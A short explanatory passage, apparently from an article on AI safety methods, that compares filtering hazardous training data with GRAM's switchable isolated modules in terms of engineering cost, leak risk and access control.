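Filtering is much simpler than GRAM because it needs no change to the network or the training algorithm. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that using GRAM in production would take significant effort. A filtered model also has no hazardous module for anyone to steal or switch on by mistake. In GRAM, changing a module's multiplier from 0 to 1 restores the capability in full, so access control depends on protecting both the module's weights and the software that controls when the module is on.

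The risk of a leak weighs most against isolation when nobody needs the hazardous capability. If vetted users do need it, a developer who relies on filtering must also train and store a model that has it, and that model can leak too. If nobody needs it, the developer can delete the module permanently before release. Filtering then removes the knowledge at lower cost if the labels are accurate, but isolation is more attractive if a classifier is likely to miss a substantial share of the hazardous text.
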